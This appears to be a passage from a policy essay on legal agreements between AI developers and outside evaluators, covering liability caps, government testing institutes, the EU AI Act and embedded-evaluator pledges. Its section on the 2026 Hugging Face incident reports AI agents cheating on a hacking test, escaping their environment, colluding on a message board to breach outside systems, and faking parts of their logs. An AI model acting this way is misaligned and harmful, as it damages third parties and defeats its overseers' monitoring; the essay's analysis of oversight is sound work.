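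The hospital would have a harder case because it has no contract with the evaluator. Since *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), many US courts have refused to make auditors pay everyone who loses money by relying on a careless audit. But courts can be stricter when a person is injured or when someone has endorsed a product. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An evaluator should therefore avoid issuing anything like a seal, and its report should identify the version it tested, the dates, the access it lacked, and the dangers its tests could have missed.

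A test can also cause harm directly. Curi describes multiple incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during testing. If an evaluator runs the agent that breaks into a website, the site's owner can sue the evaluator. The developer's safe harbor doesn't protect the evaluator from that suit, because the owner never agreed to it. The parties need to settle who runs the test environment, who can disconnect it from the internet, and who pays if an agent escapes. A small evaluator should usually ask the developer to host the environment.

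Evaluators can also be drawn into investigations of developers. The FTC plans to request information from METR, according to *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026), which cites CBS News. Even an evaluator that has done nothing wrong has to pay lawyers to search its files. It also has to work out which developers its NDAs require it to notify before it hands anything over.

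### Indemnities, caps and insurance

Most contracts divide these risks with indemnities, which shift losses from one party to the other, and liability caps, which limit how much a party can owe. A carve-out exempts certain claims from the cap. Insurance may pay part of what a party still owes. An evaluator has to read all of these together, because a low cap offers little protection if the most expensive claim is exempt from it.

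For example, suppose the eight-person nonprofit described earlier has $400,000 in reserves and an insurance policy that pays up to $1 million after the nonprofit pays the first $50,000. The developer's draft caps each side's liability at $250,000, which the nonprofit could survive. But the cap doesn't cover breach of confidentiality, so liability for that is unlimited.

An attacker then steals an employee's password and posts 3,000 transcripts online, including the unreleased model's hidden reasoning. The developer says competitors used the transcripts to copy its training methods and claims $20 million. That loss would be hard to prove, but this example assumes the claim succeeds. The table shows what happens under three versions of the confidentiality term, excluding legal fees.

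| Limit on confidentiality claims | Does the insurer pay? | Developer recovers | Nonprofit has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $1.4 million | Nothing |
| None | No | $400,000 | Nothing |
| $1 million | Yes | $1 million | $350,000 |
| $1 million | No | $400,000 | Nothing |
| $250,000 | Yes | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| $250,000 | No | $250,000 | $150,000 |

Even with unlimited liability, the developer recovers at most 7% of its loss, because the nonprofit evaluator has no more money. Compared with a $1 million cap, unlimited liability gets the developer only $400,000 more, or 2% of the loss, and bankrupts the evaluator. It would also add little incentive for care, since an evaluator that could lose all its reserves already has strong reason to be careful. The developer would reduce the risk more by keeping the transcripts on its own servers.

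Insurance coverage can matter as much as the size of the cap. Many policies exclude liability that the customer took on only by contract, and some exclude the lost value of trade secrets. If the insurer refuses to pay, a $1 million liability would ruin the nonprofit, so a cap at that level would not protect it. Before signing, the nonprofit should send the draft clause to its insurance broker and ask in writing whether the policy covers it. If it doesn't, the nonprofit should insist on the $250,000 cap. It can reasonably accept unlimited liability for leaking secrets on purpose, since it controls whether that happens.

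Each side can indemnify the other. The developer may want the nonprofit to cover copyright claims over its test materials. The nonprofit should ask the developer to cover claims by outsiders that arise from authorized tests, along with the cost of answering subpoenas about the developer. The developer's promise is worth much more because the developer has more money. Some government institutes can't offer indemnities freely. An indemnity generally won't protect anyone who breaks the law on purpose.

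Whoever pays for a legal defense usually wants to control it. A developer defending an evaluator could settle by agreeing that the evaluator's findings were unreliable, which would badly harm the evaluator but cost the developer little. The invented clause below prevents this.

> The developer will defend the evaluator and its staff against third-party claims arising from tests that this agreement authorizes, and will pay the reasonable cost of answering legal demands about the developer. These duties do not depend on the evaluator's findings. The developer may not settle a claim by withdrawing or criticizing those findings unless the evaluator agrees. The evaluator's total liability for accidental disclosure is limited to $250,000.

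The developer's lawyers will probably object that the developer would have to pay even if the evaluator carelessly let an agent onto the internet. The parties could exclude claims caused by the evaluator breaking written containment rules, if they agree on those rules before testing starts. Little of this wording depends on which model the evaluator tests, so the parties can negotiate it before they have a project. The evaluator should still recheck its insurance before each project, because policies usually renew every year and the exclusions can change.

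## Agreements with government testing institutes

Laws on secrecy, public records and spending apply to a government institute whatever its contract with a developer says, and it can't lawfully sign some clauses that a nonprofit or other private evaluator could. But the US and British governments have tested dozens of unreleased or new models under agreements that cover more than one model. These come close to standing agreements, which the parties sign before any particular project so that they don't have to renegotiate for each one.

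### What a public body can sign

The simplest document is a memorandum of understanding. Lawyers can approve one quickly because it usually isn't binding and so creates few liabilities, but it leaves most questions about ownership and loss to other documents or general law.

A US federal laboratory can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract that Congress created in 1986. Both the laboratory and the outside partner may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the partner may contribute money. A CRADA binds both sides and settles who owns any inventions. The law governing CRADAs also lets the laboratory keep certain commercially valuable results secret for up to five years, longer than the two-year limit in OpenAI's published contract excerpts.

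Secrecy law already provides some of the protection of an NDA. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The Act doesn't stop officials from sharing information with another agency when the law allows it, so a developer that wants to limit which parts of the government see its model has to get that limit written into the agreement.

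Public-records law may require a government testing institute to release information about a developer. Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore mark its documents as confidential and get that assurance in writing. Exemption 4 protects information that the agency obtained from someone else, so it is less likely to cover the agency's own test results. This is one reason a developer might prefer a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) to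 a memorandum. British law is similar, but it exempts some commercial information only if secrecy serves the public interest better than disclosure.

Classified testing requires people with security clearances, which often take months to obtain. It can also prevent a developer from learning what the testers found. If a tester discovers that a model can break into a certain kind of government network, the engineers who could fix the model may not have clearance to read the result. The parties can prepare by getting a few of the developer's staff cleared before testing begins.

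Indemnities are the hardest clause to carry over from a private contract. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal agencies to promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so an agency generally can't accept an open-ended duty to cover a developer's losses. The hypothetical leak in the discussion of liability led to a claim of $20 million, which is twice the US testing center's annual budget of $10 million. British departments have more freedom to grant indemnities, but they need the Treasury's approval for unusual liabilities. An agency will probably strike out a developer's standard indemnity. These legal limits rarely change between projects, so the two sides need to negotiate the clause only once.

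### The US agreements from 2024 to May 2026

The first US agreements with developers date from August 29, 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed separate memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

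In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept an interagency group that brings in experts from agencies such as the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Employees of any of these agencies might help test a model, so a developer that signed with NIST was in practice dealing with the other agencies too.

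CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. They cover testing before and after release, as well as other research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It doesn't say when this happened or which terms changed, and it doesn't name the earlier partners, though OpenAI and Anthropic must be among them.

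The two announcements suggest the purpose shifted. In 2024 the institute wanted to study safety risks and ways to reduce them. By 2026 the center was also testing models to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and NIST no longer mentioned the British institute. Access had deepened in at least one respect, because developers frequently supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments.

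NIST hasn't published the text of any of these agreements, so a private evaluator can't copy their terms. The announcements give the parties, dates and general purpose, but not how many days of testing the center gets, who may see the results, whether the center may publish them, or how either side can end the agreement.

### The voluntary framework of August 2026

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2, and the Federal Register published it three days later. In addition to the existing individual agreements, the order gave agencies 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses or advance clearance for AI models.

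Under the order, agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and may then give early access to selected "trusted partners". *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also makes the final decision about which models meet it. The federation proposes that independent research centers check the government's assessments. It thinks the extra cost would be manageable because these centers already have defense contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This is also an argument for arranging contracts in advance.

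The 30 days could delay private evaluators. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a public-records lawsuit, describes the government's access as exclusive and as coming before developers provide the model "to any other entity". The Federation of American Scientists says only that the access comes before release to trusted partners. If the *Complaint*'s description is right, an evaluator such as METR would have to wait until the government had finished. If a developer planned to launch a model 35 days after completing it, and the government used its full 30, an outside evaluator would have five days left, even with a contract signed a year earlier.

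On August 3 a White House official said that the administration had finalized the tests, but didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The administration has not made the framework public, but participating companies can see it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

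Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the text of the AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month. The small news site Bot Mutiny reports in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) that the government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. One was a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

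The government's reasons for withholding that document are odd. It cited Exemption 1, which covers classified information, although Protect Democracy's complaint quotes a White House official who implied in August that the framework was unclassified. It also cited Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 5, which mostly protects internal government discussions. Exemption 5 may be hard to defend if officials gave the same document to half a dozen companies. According to Bot Mutiny's description of the index, the government didn't claim Exemption 4, which protects companies' commercial secrets, for this document.

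### When the institution changes

The US testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had three names in just over two years. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, reports that one director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The replacement was presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST quoted as the center's director when it announced the May agreements. The head of NIST has been acting director since the resignation.

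The Associated Press also reported in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that political officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Nobody has shown publicly that the new arrangement changed a test result.

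There is better evidence that the center stopped publishing. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a June Wall Street Journal report that the administration had ordered the center to stop releasing reports on leading models' abilities. Later that month Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked two White House officials in a letter to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that public reports let the center help other researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. By November the center still wasn't publishing, according to the Associated Press.

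The center's access to models seems to have survived these changes. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements, including some of models that were still unreleased. A separate CRADA with the data company Scale AI survived two name changes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the partners announced the agreement in February 2025 and published their first test in October 2026. The test has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale has used it to evaluate about 30 models.

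The public has lost more than the developers or the center. An agreement that lets the center publish doesn't require it to, so the government could stop the reports without breaking any promise to a company. Researchers who counted on reading the center's findings had no contract to enforce. To protect against this, an agreement would have to require the center to publish at least a short summary of each test by a fixed date, and probably let someone outside the government enforce that requirement.

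Developers' lawyers approved sharing secrets with a technical measurement agency, but staff there now reportedly answer to a political office as well. The Commerce Department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the bureau sent Anthropic a directive on June 12, 2026 that led to a worldwide suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. The complaint doesn't connect the directive to the center's tests, but a lawyer would still want to know whether officials may use the results of voluntary testing to suspend a product.

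A developer could ask for a clause that limits the use of its information to testing, names the offices that may receive it, and requires notice if the center's reporting line changes. Such a clause can't override a court order or a statute, and a president can probably obtain the information anyway, but the developer would know about the change and could suspend the agreement before sharing more.

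Private evaluators' agreements need a smaller change. A 2024 NDA that lets an evaluator warn "the US AI Safety Institute" about a dangerous model refers to a body that has since been renamed. Adding "or its successor" fixes this. If the evaluator doubts that the successor will act on a warning, the NDA should also name a second recipient.

### The British institute

AISI has published more about how it tests models than about its contracts with developers. The British government has published short memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025), which are voluntary and not legally binding. They deal largely with economic growth and public services. They mention work with AISI but don't set a testing period or grant a right to publish. The detailed terms on which developers share unreleased models with AISI remain unpublished.

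*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its first year, is more useful to a negotiator. It lists the access AISI needs for good tests: a version of the model without safety training, the ability to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model, and regular conversations with the developer's own testers. AISI also wants developers to promise not to log its test questions. In return, it restricts information to named groups of staff and uses code names for companies and tests.

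AISI divides its testing into three tiers. The first is automated and takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If the results are worrying, the second adds manual work by experts and takes another one to two weeks. The third can include studies of whether the model helps people with dangerous tasks and can last several weeks. AISI called this its ideal rather than its normal practice.

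AISI estimates that the first two tiers take 14 to 28 days, which would leave 2 to 16 of the 30 days in the US order for the most thorough tests. Thirty days is enough to test a model that raises no concerns, but it might not be enough for the most dangerous models, which need all three tiers. An agreement should therefore let the testers extend the period if early results are bad.

AISI's best method for saving time is to design its experiments, review them and draft the report before it receives the model, so that testers can start at once. It was also considering running most tests on an earlier "proxy" model similar enough to the final one. Preparing in advance involves little legal work, and any evaluator can do it while waiting for a signature.

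An agreement with AISI has never guaranteed access. Google DeepMind, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro without early testing. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which helps it pay for staff and computing but gives it no power to demand access to a model.

### Whether repeat testing became faster

No public evidence shows that repeat testing became faster under either government's agreements. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first memoranda, about two a month, and AISI carried out 30 assessments between 2023 and 2025. Both institutes could therefore test often, but these totals don't measure whether each developer handed over later models faster than its first. The institutes were also hiring staff and building software during this time, so they might have sped up even if every test had needed a new contract.

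The agreements have probably saved some time, since the parties don't have to agree again on basic secrecy terms. But NIST stresses that it drafted the May 2026 agreements to be flexible, and flexible terms often leave the details of each test for later discussion. Scale's CRADA took 20 months to produce its first public test. Most of that time presumably went to research, because the partners had to choose a subject, write the questions and have experts review them. To measure the legal time saved, the institutes could publish the kind of pooled request log suggested earlier for private evaluators.

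### What a legal duty settles

Developers can decline testing under all these agreements, and under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact between the administration and AI companies from September 2026. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds have urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing. California's AI safety law already requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

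The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused. Companies that don't sign must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

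Signatories have to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff when they assess a model's most serious risks. They can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they have to allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

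The code also calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Its examples include access to a model's internal values where a test requires it, but it sets no fixed list. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to fill this gap. Developers and evaluators can still disagree about whether a particular test needs full inspection of the model, but evaluators can now cite a public standard rather than rely on the developer's goodwill.

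The terms for research after release are more precise. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought, and a version with few safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. They also can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, which is three times the 10 days suggested earlier for confidentiality review.

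| Question | US voluntary arrangements | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer allow outside testing? | No | Usually, if it has signed the code |
| How long does testing last? | Up to 30 days under the order | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| Can findings come out? | Terms unpublished; CAISSI has stopped publishing | After release, developers can usually delay them by 30 business days at most |
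| What happens if the developer refuses? | No stated penalty | Possible fines for breaching the Act |
| Who pays for leaks and lawsuits? | Terms unpublished | Left to the contract |

The two testing periods are similar in length, since 20 business days is about 28 calendar days, but the American figure is a maximum, while the European figure is the time that is normally enough. A government that tested for three days would be within the American limit, but a developer that offered three days would have to justify it under the European provision.

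The AI Act also gives the European Commission powers that no memorandum provides. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, which should give its executives a reason to respond to an evaluator's draft contract.

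Evaluators still need that contract. The code requires them to protect confidential information and have suitable security, but the parties must define what is confidential, cap liability and decide who pays if a test goes wrong. The Act also gives regulators much less power over a model that a company uses only internally and never offers in Europe. A company could exploit the exception for developers that can't find an evaluator by negotiating so slowly that no qualified evaluator signs in time. Regulators could prevent this by asking for the dates on which each side sent its drafts. A developer that already had a standing agreement with a qualified evaluator could hardly claim that none was available.

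## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and its outside investigation

OpenAI seems to have had no agreement ready for an outside incident investigation when it needed one in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking ability, its AI agents left their test environment and breached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The attack grew out of efforts to cheat on the test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated on OpenAI's premises and published these findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor.

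### The timeline

The dates below come mostly from Wijk and colleagues. Fortune (2026) supplies the dates on which the two companies disclosed the breach.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 7 | OpenAI begins launching the test runs that led to the incident |
| July 11 | Agents start attacking Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| Not public | OpenAI realizes that its own agents were responsible |
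| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |
| Not public | OpenAI first asks METR to investigate |
| July 28 | METR publishes a proposal for investigations of this kind |
| July 29 | METR and OpenAI reach an agreement, and access starts that evening |
| Not public | The parties sign written terms, if they did |
| July 29–31, August 5–6, August 15–16 | The investigators work at OpenAI |
| August 26 | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |

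Outsiders can't measure how long OpenAI and METR negotiated without the missing dates, but it can't have been very long. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took a week or more after the agents first misbehaved to recognize that the hackers were its own models. OpenAI therefore couldn't have asked METR to investigate them much before mid-July, so the request and the negotiation fit into about two weeks. The hypothetical nonprofit in the earlier timetable needed 50 to 80 days. METR had an advantage because it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only a month before. An evaluator that OpenAI's lawyers had never dealt with would probably have waited longer.

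### What METR proposed and what it got

METR published its proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, one day before it reached the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth.

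Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, and how the models' reasoning changed. They would ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also look for causes, such as training that rewarded similar behavior, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

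The access METR proposed was deeper than the access it received.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, but no access to the unreleased model that was mainly responsible |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board |
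| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data, ideally with experiments that remove parts of it | Excluded, because the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model after the incident, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution because the model had just hacked another company, but it also meant that METR couldn't test whether the model would do it again. A future agreement could allow supervised runs on an isolated machine.

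The agreement limited METR to seven questions about the agents' behavior. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behavior. The parties left out whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have caused more severe harm, and how training had produced the behavior. They also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

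The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR distinguished its brief review from a comprehensive investigation of root causes. METR's proposal also defended starting small, since a full investigation could take weeks or months and a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. But even the narrower one needed OpenAI's permission. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and that would work with groups such as METR.

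### Where the 28 days went

METR and OpenAI published 28 days after reaching their agreement. The original plan allowed only two days on site. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received the full copy of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions from what they had seen.

OpenAI then invited them back twice. After the second visit, the company checked the roughly 285 transcripts it had supplied by then and estimated that they held about 30% of the relevant activity. With the much larger set available in mid-August, METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that had produced them. METR learned only then that some agents had succeeded in faking small parts of their own records, which a report based on the first two days would have missed.

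METR asked for broader data on August 3 but offered to proceed without it if the report described the gap. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting everything would have taken substantial extra time. On August 14, OpenAI agreed to provide most of what METR sought in a revised request. Agreeing beforehand on which records an investigator receives might have saved some of those 11 days, though engineers would still have had to assemble the files.

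OpenAI had METR's drafts for review for about 10 of the 28 days, including roughly five days in early August and three just before publication. During the five-day review it was also collecting more transcripts, so a faster review might not have brought the report forward by the same amount.

Some of the risk to the evidence arose before METR arrived. By July 19, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held the message board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, nine days before the agreement. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any way that mattered, but it couldn't rule this out. A standing agreement could require a developer to copy its records as soon as it suspects an incident, even if it hasn't chosen an investigator, but this wouldn't protect the records before then.

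### Control over the findings

METR's July proposal also discussed how investigators should share their findings. For this investigation, OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could give a general description of the engagement's scope and terms, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. This resembles the confidentiality review described earlier, but its definition of confidential information is broad enough to cover most of what an investigator might discover.

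To make the redactions visible, METR negotiated wording to describe them and stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR had sent OpenAI more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let it publish only 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI didn't show METR its own report before the two reports came out.

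METR accepted no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 in free model access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected their judgment during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, which are unflattering enough to suggest that OpenAI didn't dictate them. Readers still can't tell how the report would have read without that worry.

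On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted METR's and Redwood's access to information. Part of the answer is in METR's published list of exclusions. Three weeks later, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a Senate subcommittee about the incident, wider patterns in AI agents' behavior, and how to anticipate future incidents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems".

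The subcommittee's chairman said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His absence made METR's freedom to speak more important. Painter testified by invitation, but OpenAI's published contract excerpts let an evaluator disclose confidential information only when a law or court order requires it. METR's terms may differ, but any investigator should get written permission to brief lawmakers who request it without legally requiring it.

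### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

The agreement set METR's scope and redaction terms before its team arrived. OpenAI's rules for its own employees may have been less settled. About five weeks after the reports came out, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1 and reported that they were fired for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

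Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation had no precedent, that internal policies "were being developed in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood.

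Balesni also took part in the Hugging Face investigation, but the letter's account of his dismissal concerns his separate work with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

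Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to the news site The Information.

OpenAI disputes their version. In a statement on October 9, it said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to Forlini, the company gave no specific reasons and didn't link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

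The public record consists mostly of statements by people with a stake in the dispute. It doesn't include the policies, the messages Korbak sent METR, or the findings of OpenAI's inquiry. OpenAI described its policies as "clear", while the researchers described them as still in development. Both could be accurate, since a company might have a clear general rule against sharing secrets but no settled rule about what its contact may tell an investigator it has just invited in.

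### Which employees may say what

An access agreement binds the developer and the evaluator, but the developer's employees also have duties under their employment contracts and internal policies. If those duties conflict with the agreement, an employee can help an investigator in good faith and still break a company rule.

OpenAI's staff couldn't have worked out from the seven questions how much they could tell METR. For example, several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May 2026. This bears on whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, a question the parties had excluded. OpenAI could have redacted the remark and didn't, so it presumably had no strong objection, but a researcher couldn't have known that during the conversation.

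The agreement should therefore name the employees, or at least the roles, who may speak to the evaluator, the subjects they may discuss and the channels they may use. Someone must be available to settle doubtful cases within hours, since an investigator on a two-day visit can't wait a week. The developer should give its staff matching written instructions and promise not to punish anyone for following them. US contract law generally lets two parties give a third person an enforceable right, but the agreement should state that intention because the employees won't have signed it.

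Such a clause would almost certainly not have prevented Wang's dismissal, if the reason she reports was the real one, because rules about evaluators do not cover an executive's inbox. Balesni's work with other companies also fell outside an agreement between OpenAI and METR, although a general policy on outside contacts might have helped him.

Korbak's case is the only one in which the clause could plausibly have mattered, and whether it would have depends on facts that aren't public. If he shared something he reasonably thought he was allowed to share, written instructions could have prevented the dispute. If he knowingly broke a clear rule, another clause wouldn't have stopped him, though it would have made the violation easier to prove. If OpenAI wanted to remove him for some other reason, a clause would have made his removal harder to justify but might not have prevented it. The policies,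 with their dates, and his messages to METR would do much to establish which of these happened.

There is a case for the clause even if Korbak is wrong, because employees who have watched a company fire an evaluator's main contact, without learning which messages the company found unacceptable, have good reason to volunteer less to the next investigator. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That hasn't obviously happened. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, and OpenAI made a new agreement with Transluce that autumn. But an evaluator that keeps its access can still learn less if employees are afraid to talk.

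## The embedded-evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

OpenAI and METR agreed on the Hugging Face investigation within about two weeks, but it covered only seven questions and, at first, two days on site. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each made a much broader promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Both companies promised this voluntarily, so the time each took to act on it is a rough measure of how fast a willing developer can sign such an agreement.

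### The September pledges

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not the others followed. According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place alongside a bank's own staff.

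Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on September 12. Amodei had posted about two and a half hours earlier, judging by the times encoded in the ID numbers of their posts on X. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted within 30 hours of Amodei. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published six days later, links to all five posts as calls for embedding outside organizations.

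A post on X is not a contract. Google and Meta had already given METR access to internal models for its early-2026 pilot, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements with the US government. But those agreements covered testing models, not giving outsiders an employee's view of the company.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month, and describes the relevant part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without letting anyone into its offices, so Altman's promise went well beyond the Accord.

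### Counting the days

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after September 12 |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei and Altman post their pledges | 0 |
| September 18 | The AI Evaluator Forum publishes its minimum conditions | 6 |
| October 15 | Anthropic announces that METR's access has begun | 33 |
| November 13 | Transluce announces its agreement with OpenAI | 62 |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | 65 |
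| Early December | Transluce's access is due to begin | About 80 |

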